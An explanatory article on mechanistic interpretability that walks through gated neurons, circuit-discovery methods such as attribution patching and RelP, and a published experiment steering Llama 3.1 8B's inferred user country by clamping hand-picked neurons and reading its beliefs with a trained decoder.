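# Choosing neurons by hand after circuit discovery to steer a language model's beliefs

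## Neurons, circuits and what it means for a model to hold a belief

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until the predictions are good. Nobody specifies the steps the model uses, so a researcher who wants to know how it produced a particular answer has to work backwards from the finished network. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and one common procedure has two stages. First, circuit discovery, a largely automated search, finds the few hundred or so internal units that contribute most to a given output. The researcher then reviews those units by hand, picks a few, changes their values while the model runs, and observes the effect on the output.

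When a model's output depends on an assumption about the user, such as their country or gender, the procedure can steer what the model "believes" about them. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. They used hand-picked sets of 8, 14 and 26 neurons to steer its guess about where a user lived. Understanding such an experiment requires some knowledge of how the network is built and a measurable definition of "belief".

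### From tokens to logits

Llama is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer of the network (Llama 3.1 8B has 32) adds two things to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write one layer as a plain sum:

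stream after layer *i* = stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention block moves information between positions, so the vector at the last word can pick up information from the third. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. Because each block only adds to the residual stream, researchers can ask how much any one component contributed to the final scores.

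Neurons sit inside the MLP block, which expands the stream vector into a much longer list of numbers and then projects that list back down to the stream's width. A neuron is one entry in the longer list. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) produced a written description of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 per layer.

Llama's MLP blocks are gated, which changes what a neuron can do. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe each neuron by three weight vectors: a gate vector and an input vector, which read from the stream, and an output vector, which writes to it. Call the stream vector (after a rescaling step) *x*. The computation then runs:

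1. *g* = gate vector · *x*, a measure of how strongly the gate's direction is present.
2. *u* = input vector · *x*, the same for the input direction.
3. *a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*. This is the neuron's activation.
4. The block adds *a* × output vector to the stream.

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. With *u* = 2, the activation is about 5.7 when *g* = 3 and about −0.3 when *g* = −3, so in the second case the gate is nearly closed.

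It matters that researchers read the number at step 3 rather than after step 4. The multiplication in step 3 treats every neuron separately, which makes the single neuron a natural unit. The projection back to the stream then blends thousands of neurons together, so no single coordinate of the result is special. When Arora and colleagues searched for circuits in both places, the circuits built from activations were about a hundred times smaller than those built from the block's output.

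### Two sides of one neuron

If we change *u* to −2 in the example above, the activation becomes −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it. The activation's sign is called the neuron's polarity. Strong activations of either sign are normal in a gated network, so researchers label the two sides separately. For example, L23/N8079- means the negative side of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

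A neuron's positive and negative sides can respond to quite different text. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(*g*) is close to *g*, so the activation is roughly *g* × *u*, which equals ¼[(*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²]. The stream vector must therefore line up with the sum of the two reading vectors to produce a large positive value, and with their difference to produce a large negative one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that these two directions are roughly at right angles, and they count every neuron as two features, one per sign.

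A neuron's positive and negative sides sometimes respond to related concepts. Choi and colleagues found a neuron whose strongest negative activations fall on text about the Pacific Northwest (Portland, Puget Sound) and whose strongest positive activations fall on mentions of the east coast and the eastern Sierra. Other pairings look arbitrary. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that activates positively on code with minus signs and on formal text about positive and negative polarity, and negatively on phrases about time, such as "it wasn't until 1817". Anyone who picks a neuron by its description and ignores the sign can end up amplifying the wrong side.

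### Why researchers left neurons and came back

Even the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation alone may respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The standard example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study at the AI company Anthropic of a tiny one-layer model in which one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models.

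Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model gets that one right and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

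A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a baseline plus a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, and a penalty during training keeps most of the weights at zero. "Towards Monosemanticity" used sparse autoencoders trained on 8 billion data points to decompose 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, which were easier to interpret than the neurons. The approach spread quickly. A related method, the transcoder, uses similar sparse features to imitate the whole MLP block, predicting its output from its input.

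Researchers must train learned features for each model, and the features never reproduce the original network exactly, which leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. Two results in 2026 suggested that plain neurons work better than earlier comparisons had indicated. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of its performance on a grammar task, choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are". This circuit was as compact as those they built from autoencoder features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had read their activations in the wrong place, after the projection. However, the test sentences were short and built from templates, and a model's representation of its user could easily be messier than subject-verb agreement.

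Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the features learned by 13 open-source transcoders. Only a minority were near-copies of single neurons, but in late layers these near-copies made up roughly half or more of all feature activity. They were also the only features that reappeared reliably when training started from a different random seed.

The renewed case for using neurons has limits that matter when choosing them by hand. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder across the rest of their range. They also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase in about three quarters of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Descriptions of neurons are generally written from their highest activations. Choi and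 colleagues, who wrote the descriptions for Llama, warned that the neurons with the most influence on an answer are often active at lower levels, which the descriptions may not cover.

### Circuits, reading and intervening

A circuit is a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Its nodes are units such as neurons, and its edges are the influences of one unit on another. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a circuit for the answer "Austin" might include neurons that respond to Dallas, others that respond to Texas, and others that push the output towards the name of a capital. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that explain a capability over a whole dataset from circuits that explain one answer to one prompt. A neuron that matters in one prompt's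 circuit may be missing from another's.

Researchers usually find candidates by computing an attribution score, which estimates how much each unit contributed to the output. The score is a prediction about cause, so they still need to test it.

A similar gap separates reading an activation from intervening on it. Researchers often read activations with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to recover some fact (the user's gender, for example) from a layer's numbers. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out, a successful probe shows that the information is there and leaves open whether the model uses it. An intervention changes the activation partway through a run and lets the rest of the network carry on from the altered value. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

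- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which may be a value the network rarely meets in normal use.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset.
- Patching replaces it with a value recorded on a different input.
- Steering pushes it in a chosen direction, most simply by multiplying it by a number α.

Under this kind of steering, α = 1 changes nothing, α = 0 is zero ablation, α = 2 doubles the activation, and a negative α flips its polarity. The automatic description of L23/N8079- covers only what the neuron responds to, which is the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues tested its effect on the model's answers by varying its α between 0 and 2 on 50 questions like the Dallas one. On most of them, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

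### What "belief" means here

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the Transluce work that contains the country experiment, starts from the observation that if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, the model may well answer in euros. Asked "what is the capital", it answers Paris. If the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the answers would have been for Japan. The model has in effect inferred a country, and that inference shapes its answers to questions that never mention one. This literature uses "belief" to mean an inference of that kind, and "user model" to mean the collection of such inferences about the user, as represented in the network's activations.

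A model's revealed belief about a user is measured by asking the model follow-up questions and checking what its answers take for granted. For example, if it is asked where the user can renew a driving licence and names an office in Tokyo, it presupposes that the user is in Japan. The revealed belief is the average or majority value across the answers, and it may be false. Using a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activations, on synthetic prompts. They then tested it on real conversations whose participants had stated their gender. The decoder's output matched the participants' actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

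Revealed beliefs depend on the questions asked as well as on the model. When the researchers asked Llama to write a third-person story about the user, the character was female almost every time, whatever the conversation had been about. They found only two prompts that worked well for measuring the 8B model's beliefs about gender in these real conversations.

A representation of the user also has to pass a test of control, in which changing it should change the model's answers to match. This proved much harder than reading. A decoder using one middle layer could read user attributes about as well as one using every layer, but only the latter could reliably steer the model's behaviour. The researchers write that passing both tests would not prove that anyone had found the model's "true" representation, which "may not even be a well-defined object".

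Philosophers generally use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true, but they disagree about what having that attitude consists of. On a dispositional view, believing that it is raining means being disposed to act and speak accordingly, such as by taking an umbrella or saying yes when asked. On a representational view, it means having an inner state with that content that produces such behaviour. Revealed belief fits the dispositional view fairly well, because it is only a pattern in answers. Looking for the neurons behind the pattern makes sense only if there is an inner state to find, which is closer to the representational view.

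The network may have no single state that stands for *this user is French*. Perhaps "Eiffel Tower" makes "euro" more likely through one path and "Paris" more likely through another. Viegas (2024) raised this worry in a talk, asking whether a probe that labels a user wealthy after the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" had detected an attribute of the user or only of the user's words. Interventions can provide some evidence. If changing a few neurons changes the model's answers about the currency, the capital and the licence office together, a shared state becomes more plausible, and if only the currency answer changes, it becomes less so. Such experiments don't settle whether a shared state would amount to belief in any richer sense, with understanding behind it.

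In outline, the procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the belief through the model's answers to follow-up questions.
2. Narrow the network to a circuit with attribution scores.
3. Choose a few neurons from the circuit by hand, with their polarity.
4. Set their activations to new values while the model runs.
5. Test whether the belief moves, and whether the chosen neurons are the reason.

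## A published case from start to finish: steering a model's guess about a user's country

Transluce's country experiment was a small part of a larger project. Choi and colleagues trained a tool to report, from a language model's activations, what the model had inferred about its user. To test the tool, they needed an independent way to change the model's inference and see whether the tool detected the change, so they steered hand-picked neurons. The write-up reflects this focus, covering the measurement of beliefs at length and the choice of neurons in a few sentences.

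Researchers had been looking for chatbots' internal representations of their users for some time. Viegas and Martin Wattenberg argued in *The System Model and the User Model* (2023) that developers should monitor how a chatbot represents its user and itself, and show both on a dashboard. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), generated synthetic conversations from stereotypes about users, trained probes to read the users' attributes from the activations, and changed the activations to alter the chatbot's replies. In a 2024 talk on such probes, Viegas reported 97% accuracy for the "lower" socioeconomic status direction.

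Choi and colleagues thought this work failed to distinguish what is true of the user from what the model believes. A probe trained on users' actual gender learns to recover that gender even when the model has guessed wrong. The model's replies depend on its guess, so the researchers set out to measure that guess.

### Measuring what the model takes for granted

The researchers infer a model's revealed belief from what its answers to follow-up questions presuppose. A second model judges what each answer presupposes, and the researchers combine these judgments.

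They worked out the details on a dataset called SynthSys, which covers 80 attributes. Each example pairs a system prompt (background instructions placed before the conversation) that reveals something about the user with a question whose answer should depend on it. In one example, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The belief then comes out as follows:

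1. The model answers the question twice.
2. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and gets a multiple-choice question about which value of the attribute the assistant was assuming. One option is "none of the above". The researchers repeat the question with the options in ten different orders, or six for gender.
3. They record the probability the judge gives to each option, and average over all the answers and orders.

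Suppose the attribute is gender and the user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding. One answer recommends a dress, and the judge gives "female" a probability of 0.9. The other recommends a dress or a smart suit, and the judge gives "female" 0.3. The revealed belief for "female" is the average, 0.6.

A figure like 0.6 can be misleading because models have defaults. Llama tends to assume that a user lives in the United States, so a system prompt hinting at an American user would seem to work even if the model ignored it. To account for such defaults, the researchers ran the same question with an empty system prompt as a baseline. They kept an example only if the intended value ranked first and exceeded its baseline by more than 0.01. The wedding example would pass with a baseline of 0.55 but not with one of 0.65.

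The margin of 0.01 is small for averages of only two answers each. Even if a hint had no effect, chance could push its average past the baseline by that much in a large share of cases. The filter still removed most candidates. For the 8B model, 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed, or about one in five. For the 70B version of Llama, about one in four passed.

In the surviving examples, the model's belief matches the truth by construction. Telling the two apart requires real conversations, where the model may guess wrong.

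### An answer that a circuit can start from

Free-text answers suit this definition of belief but are awkward for circuit discovery. Attribution scores trace influence backwards from a specific output, such as the logit of one token, but in an answer about licence offices, the model's assumption about the country is spread over several sentences. A second dataset, SelfDescribe, condenses the assumption into a word or two.

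Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini wrote 4,000 short first-person descriptions for the dataset, 1,000 for each of four attributes: gender, country, occupation and religion. Country has 62 possible values. The descriptions hint at the attribute through stereotypes without stating it. One user cannot start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew, and another, labelled female, feels anxious when shopping for clothes in person. Because the users are invented, the dataset tests whether Llama draws the same stereotyped conclusions as the models that wrote the descriptions.

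Each description ends with a request for a hypothetical but realistic Wikipedia infobox, the panel of basic facts beside a biography. The model might begin its reply with a name or a date of birth, so the researchers write the start of the reply themselves, up to and including "country =". This technique is called prefilling, and it means the next word will almost certainly be a country.

Arora and colleagues used the same infobox to trace circuits for gender. They explained that a trace has to run back from real output logits, so the prompt has to force the model to state its belief. They called their dataset "relatively contrived" and noted that the model does not store its inferences about the user at any fixed token position, which makes them hard to look up directly. Prefilling at least fixes the position of the answer.

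To filter SelfDescribe, Choi and colleagues had the model complete each infobox ten times. They kept a description if the judge's most probable value matched the intended one, which left 2,666 of the 4,000 for the 8B model. They mention no comparison with a baseline at this stage, so some descriptions of Americans may have passed only because Llama assumes the United States anyway. That would not affect the three countries in the neuron experiment.

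The researchers scored the model's belief after steering in two ways. In the forced-answer method, they prefilled the reply and measured the probability that the target value came next, averaged over a few capitalisations. In the free-form method, the model wrote five completions and the judge read them, as in the filtering.

Forced answers give smooth curves and can detect a small shift, say from 0.02 to 0.05, that five sampled completions would probably miss. But they show what the model will say when made to name a country, which may differ from what it assumes when nobody asks. On SelfDescribe, the free-form method is not much broader, because it repeats the filtering procedure and so appears to start from the same prefilled infobox.

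| Measurement | Follow-up prompt | How the belief is read |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | A question whose answer depends on the attribute | Judge, over 2 answers |
| SelfDescribe filtering | Infobox, prefilled up to the attribute | Judge, over 10 completions |
| Real conversations, gender only | An infobox and an obituary | Judge, over 10 answers to each; the two must agree |
| Country, after steering through the decoder | Infobox | Judge, over 5 completions |
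| Country, after steering neurons | Infobox, prefilled up to "country =" | Probability of the target country coming next |

The last row is far from meeting the definition, because the neuron experiment checked only what went into the box and included no questions about the currency or the licence office.

### A second model that reads the activations

The tool that Choi and colleagues were building, the decoder, follows LatentQA, the method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. It works like this:

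1. Llama, the subject model, processes a prompt, and the researchers record its activations at each token of the user's message.
2. They give the decoder a row of question marks, one for each recorded token, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"
3. As the decoder runs, they overwrite its own activations at the question marks with the recorded ones.
4. The decoder answers in ordinary language. During training, its weights change to make the correct answer more likely.

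The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, because the team had found in earlier work that models have privileged access to their own representations. To make the training data, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 turned the filtered SynthSys examples into about 490,000 questions with answers, some multiple-choice and some open. The recordings leave out the system prompt, which reveals the user's attribute, so the decoder has to rely on whatever information the subject model has carried over into its representations of the user's message.

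They compared two main designs. The first inserts the residual stream from layer 15 of the subject model, about halfway up, into layer 0 of the decoder. The second inserts the stream from every layer into the matching layer of the decoder. They trained each design three times, with the examples in a different order each time.

The decoder scored 61% for actual gender and 73% for revealed belief on real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and chatbots, with survey data on the participants. When the researchers asked Llama directly, it named the actual gender 56% of the time, so the decoder's lead is small. If men and women are about equally common in the data, always guessing one of them would score around 50%. On revealed belief, the decoder did better than a linear probe trained on the participants' actual gender. That comparison is somewhat uneven, because the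 probe was given only the last five tokens before the reply, at one middle layer, although it had the advantage of training on the same kind of conversation as the test.

The 73% figure covers only conversations with a clear revealed belief. The researchers asked for an infobox and an obituary, and kept a conversation if both pointed to the same gender, whether or not it was the right one. For the other attributes, including the region where the participant lived, they could not find prompts without heavy bias, and with the 70B model they had this problem for every attribute. So there is no evidence from real conversations that anyone can measure or steer Llama's belief about where its user lives.

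On the 70B model, the decoder matched the participants' actual gender 47% of the time. The model's own answers matched 26% of the time when it was asked directly, and 6% when the question included multiple-choice options. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. The smaller model may answer more freely because its training was less effective at teaching it to refuse questions about a user's gender.

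The two designs read the model's beliefs about equally well. But on SelfDescribe's descriptions of country, occupation and religion, a decoder trained without six of the SynthSys attributes, including religious affiliation and geographic region, did worse than simply asking the model. So the decoder had little advantage in reading country, the attribute in the neuron experiment. It was useful because it gave a second estimate of the model's belief, based on the activations instead of the model's reply.

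### Steering through the decoder

Choi and colleagues tested whether the subject model, Llama, relies on what the decoder reads from its activations. They tried to make Llama guess Lebanon for a user from Switzerland. They had GPT-5.1 write ten questions with answers that fit Lebanon, calculated how the recorded activations would have to change for the decoder to give those answers, and adjusted them in 20 small steps. Then they put the adjusted activations back into Llama and measured its revealed belief.

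With the all-layer decoder, the procedure worked for most pairs of attribute values. The probability of the original value fell and that of the target rose, both in the decoder's answers and in Llama's behaviour. The decoder's answers changed almost immediately and Llama's behaviour changed more gradually, as one might expect, since the procedure optimises the decoder's answers.

With the layer-15 decoder, the edits changed the decoder's answers just as readily but Llama's behaviour much less, so they altered little that Llama relied on. One plausible reason is that by layer 15 the attention blocks have already copied information about the user to later positions, where an edit to the user's message at that layer cannot reach it. Editing every layer leaves fewer such copies untouched. Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

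Their other variants also showed how little reading ability tells anyone about control:

- A decoder trained on the general-purpose data of Pan and colleagues read SelfDescribe almost perfectly and steered significantly worse.
- A decoder that read from inside the attention blocks matched the others at reading and could not steer.
- Training on unfiltered SynthSys data hurt reading and left steering almost the same.

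The gap makes it harder to trust the decoder. When the researchers steer with the decoder, its mistakes carry over into the edits, so agreement between the decoder and the model is partly a product of the method. A fairer test would change the model's belief without using the decoder, then check whether the decoder's output reflects the change. The researchers used neurons to change the belief this way.

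### Finding and clamping the country neurons

Choi and colleagues started with SelfDescribe prompts that shared one revealed belief, such as France. They ran Arora and colleagues' circuit discovery method on these prompts, then searched the resulting circuit by hand for neurons that were "highly influential to the model's revealed belief". They selected 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. The France set is about 0.003% of the model's neurons.

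During the search, they measured the belief as the probability of the first token of the country's name. For South Korea, that token is presumably "South", which would also begin "South Africa". This ambiguity is unlikely to matter much in a prompt about kimchi, but it could matter when steering the model's guess about a user from somewhere else.

To steer a prompt, they replaced the activation of every neuron in the set with a fixed value. They based each neuron's value on its activations on FineWeb, a very large collection of web text. They took the level that the neuron exceeds on only about one token in ten million and multiplied it by a strength *f*, trying nine strengths from 0.1 to 0.9.

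For example, if a France neuron rises above 8 on one token in ten million, then at *f* = 0.5 the researchers would hold it at 4 for every token of the user's description, whatever the description says. Multiplying the neuron's existing activation by α, as in the steering described earlier, might have little effect here, because if the neuron is near 0 when the user talks about kimchi, doubling it leaves it near 0.

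The researchers clamped the neurons only on the tokens of the description. They left the request for the infobox and the prefilled opening unclamped, so the change could reach the answer only through the attention blocks. This probably favours neurons that respond to French food or French place names, since those are active on the description's tokens. Neurons that make the model output "France" would normally act at the last token, which the researchers did not clamp.

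The rule for choosing the quantile seems to contain a mistake. Choi and colleagues say they used the 10⁻⁷ quantile if the neuron's activation was positive and the 1 − 10⁻⁷ quantile if it was negative. But the 10⁻⁷ quantile is at the low end of the range. For a neuron that ranges from about −6 to about 8, the rule as written would hold a positively activated neuron at a negative value (−3 at *f* = 0.5), so it would subtract from the stream what it was supposed to add.

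The target country became more likely as *f* rose, so the two quantiles are probably swapped in the text or counted from the top of the range. The documentation for Transluce's circuit-tracing code (Arora and Wu, *TransluceAI/circuits*) does not settle this because it does not mention the quantile clamp. It describes steering by a multiplier, where 0 switches a group of neurons off and 2 doubles it.

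The same sentence is also ambiguous about whether "the neuron's activation" means its sign at each token or the polarity it had in the circuit. Under the first reading, the clamp would hold one neuron at opposite extremes on different words of the same description. The second reading makes more sense, because the search would have picked out one polarity of each neuron.

### What happened to the model's answer

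As *f* rose, Llama gave a higher probability to the target country in the infobox. The decoder's estimate of the country followed reasonably closely, although it had not been trained on edits of this kind. Choi and colleagues plot the rise against *f*. Their control score is the average probability of the target value after the last step. They computed it for edits made through the decoder, but not for the neuron sets, because the decoder had not made those edits.

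They did calculate how well the decoder agreed with the model over many pairs of starting and target countries, and found good agreement for all three sets. To get the agreement score, they multiply the model's probability by the decoder's at each steering step and average the products. They do not specify which probabilities they use. If they use the target country's, a model and decoder both at 0.2 would score only 0.04 despite agreeing exactly, while both at 0.9 would score 0.81. A high score would then require both probabilities to be high, so it would also be indirect evidence that the neurons had moved the model.

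This time the layer-15 decoder did as well as the all-layer one. It was weak at making edits in the earlier experiment, but here it only had to report on them. Because it receives only layer 15, it cannot detect changes made in later layers, so at least some of the effective neurons must be in the first half of the network. That location is more consistent with neurons that detect clues about the user than with neurons that determine the final word.

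The results from the two kinds of steering are not fully comparable because, for country, the researchers used free-form completions after steering through the decoder and forced answers after steering neurons. They observe that the free-form curves were less smooth, so the smoother measurement could explain part of the better agreement in the neuron experiment.

The agreement does make a coincidence less likely. If the clamped neurons had only made "France" a more probable word at the end of any prompt, a decoder that takes its input from the user's message would have had no particular reason to report a French user. The possibility that Viegas raised remains, though, because the decoder may have responded to activations that resemble those of French words in the message. Its input would be much the same for words about France as for a belief that the user is French.

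### What the account of the manual search leaves out

Choi and colleagues give no rule for choosing the neurons beyond "highly influential". This could mean a high attribution score or a large effect when they clamped the neuron on its own, but they don't specify which. They also don't explain why India needed 26 neurons and South Korea 8, or how many candidates they rejected. Two people following their instructions could easily choose different sets. Arora and colleagues, who also picked neurons by hand for their circuit about state capitals, did state that they went by the neurons' written descriptions.

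They also describe no comparison with other neurons. They could have clamped 14 random neurons at the same strengths, to see how much any disturbance of that size shifts the answer, or clamped neurons that scored highly in the France circuit but were not in the final selection. The three sets for three countries partly make up for this, because general disruption is a poor explanation if each set raises the probability of its own country. The argument would be stronger if they had also reported how the France neurons affect the probability of India or South Korea.

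Finally, Choi and colleagues do not state whether they tested the neurons on prompts they had not used to find them. The design partly separates the two sets of prompts, since the France circuit came from prompts that already suggested France, and steering towards France only makes sense on prompts that suggest another country. But if the manual search judged a neuron's influence by trying it on Korean and Indian descriptions, and the plotted results came from the same descriptions, the curves would overstate how well the neurons work.

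They had few prompts to set aside in any case. The 1,000 country descriptions average about 16 for each of the 62 countries, and the filter removed some of those. In the decoder experiments, they used at most ten for each pair of countries.

Some of the materials needed to repeat the experiment are available. Transluce has released both decoder designs, in two versions each, along with its datasets and the code for generating them and for training decoders. The announcement does not mention the three neuron sets or the code for clamping them, although Arora and Wu list a user-modelling case study in their repository. In the Transluce team's next project, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) moved away from searching by hand. They observe that existing methods rely on hand-designed agents to form and test hypotheses about activations, and propose training an interpretability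 assistant end to end instead.

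## Narrowing the network to a circuit

Circuit discovery did most of the narrowing from Llama's 458,752 neurons to the handful that the researchers steered in the country experiment. It scores every neuron and typically keeps the few hundred above a cut-off. Each token position counts separately, so a 50-token prompt starts with about 23 million candidates, and scoring each one has to take little compute.

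### Testing one unit at a time

The most direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to change its activation and look at the output. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in the property of interest. In the subject-verb agreement task, the original prompt might be "The parents", which should continue with "are", and the counterfactual "The parent", which should continue with "is". Researchers record every neuron's activation on the counterfactual prompt, then rerun the original prompt with one neuron's activation replaced by its recorded value. If the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 4.0 before the swap and by 3.2 after it, the neuron accounts for 0.8 of the 4.0 difference.

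Scoring requires a separate forward pass for each component, as Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. At a hundred passes a second, scoring the 50-token prompt would take nearly three days, and scoring 300 such prompts would take more than two years. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact effects, but only in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 32,000 connections between its attention heads and MLP blocks.

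Patching one unit at a time can also miss units that matter. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behavior, patching only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Some models have such backups, where other attention heads contribute more when researchers disable an important one.

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, patching one component after another. ACDC, a 2023 method, automated the search. It works back from the output and cuts each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount, but this is still slow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) needed about 736 hours of GPU time for a study that extracted 75 circuits from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Edge attribution patching, which came soon after ACDC, uses gradients to score all the edges at once. More recently, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained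 a reinforcement-learning agent to do the pruning. The agent found circuits for behaviours outside its training, but it did not match an ordinary search on circuit size or computation.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives this rate for every neuron at once. Attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts:

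score = (activation on the original − activation on the counterfactual) × gradient

If the neuron's activation is 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.2, the score is (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8. Scoring all the neurons takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many the model has.

The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from 5 to 1, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, an output might rise by one point for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 1, then stay flat. If the neuron is at 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, swapping in the counterfactual value would lower the output by 1. But the curve is flat at 3, so the gradient and the score are both zero.

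Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, the gradient in the example is 1 at three points and 0 at the other seven. Multiplying the average, 0.3, by the difference of 3 gives 0.9, which is close to the true effect. More points would bring the estimate closer, but each requires another backward pass.

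Integrated Gradients was designed to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs. Arora and colleagues describe three ways researchers have since adapted it to units inside the network. One difference is whether the method moves the model's input from one prompt to the other or only the unit's own activation. The adapted versions do not necessarily keep the mathematical guarantees of the original.

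### RelP and the half rule

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass, which it runs through a simplified version of the network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, built it on an older technique for explaining image classifiers and other networks. Arora's team developed the same method at about the same time and adopted their name for it. The formula is the one for attribution patching with a different gradient:

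RelP score = (activation on the original − activation on the counterfactual) × gradient in the simplified model

The model runs forward as usual. In the backward pass, RelP treats these quantities as constants, at the values they took on this particular prompt:

- **Attention pattern.** These are the weights that set how much each position takes from each earlier one.
- **Normalisation.** Each block rescales the stream vector before reading it, and RelP fixes the number it divides by.
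- **SiLU gate.** SiLU(*g*) equals *g* × σ(*g*), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP fixes σ(*g*). At *g* = 3 it is about 0.95, so the gate behaves like the straight line 0.95 × *g*.

With these frozen, the only nonlinear operation left in Llama is in each MLP block, which multiplies the gate's reading *g* by the input's reading *u*. Scoring each input by multiplying it by its gradient counts this product twice. For example, ignoring the frozen factor, if *g* = 2 and *u* = 3, then *h* = *g* × *u* = 6. The gradient is 3 with respect to *g* and 2 with respect to *u*, so the scores add up to 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, twice the value they should explain. The half rule divides the gradient by two at every such product, so *g* and *u* each receive 3 and the total is 6.

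Without the rule, a contribution would double each time its path went through an MLP block, so ten blocks would multiply it by 1,024. Arora and colleagues prove that, with the rule, the contributions at each layer add up to the output.

Because RelP freezes the attention pattern, it ignores a neuron's effect on where the model attends. For example, if a neuron responds to "kimchi" and mainly makes later positions attend more to that word, RelP scores it only for the information it adds to the residual stream. Attention has to carry information about the user from the description to the answer, so a country circuit could be missing neurons of this kind.

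Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores with exact patching in eight models. They used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and only 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. They summed the scores over all the coordinates of a block's output before comparing, so the 0.956 applies to whole blocks at each position. Scores for single neurons might be less accurate.

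### What the researcher has to choose

A counterfactual prompt is easy to write for the agreement task, but a description that hints at France through several details has no obvious counterpart that differs only in country. Arora and colleagues therefore also tested an unpaired version, which compares each activation with zero, so the score is the activation times the gradient.

Scoring neurons without a prompt pair changes which ones score highly. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every prompt and its gradient is 0.2, its paired score is 0, because the activation does not change, but its unpaired score is 1.0. Unpaired circuits therefore include neurons that are always active, and Arora's team removed twelve of these by hand.

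The scores also depend on the output from which the trace starts. For agreement, the researchers traced back from the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For the questions about state capitals, they used the sum of the five highest logits, which doesn't require choosing a wrong answer in advance. But a neuron that adds 0.4 to the logit of every country after "country =" would add 2.0 to a sum of five country logits and nothing to the difference between France and South Korea. A circuit traced from the sum would therefore include neurons that make the model name a country as well as neurons that favour France. The difference seems the better starting point for steering a belief, although the researcher must pick a country to compare with.

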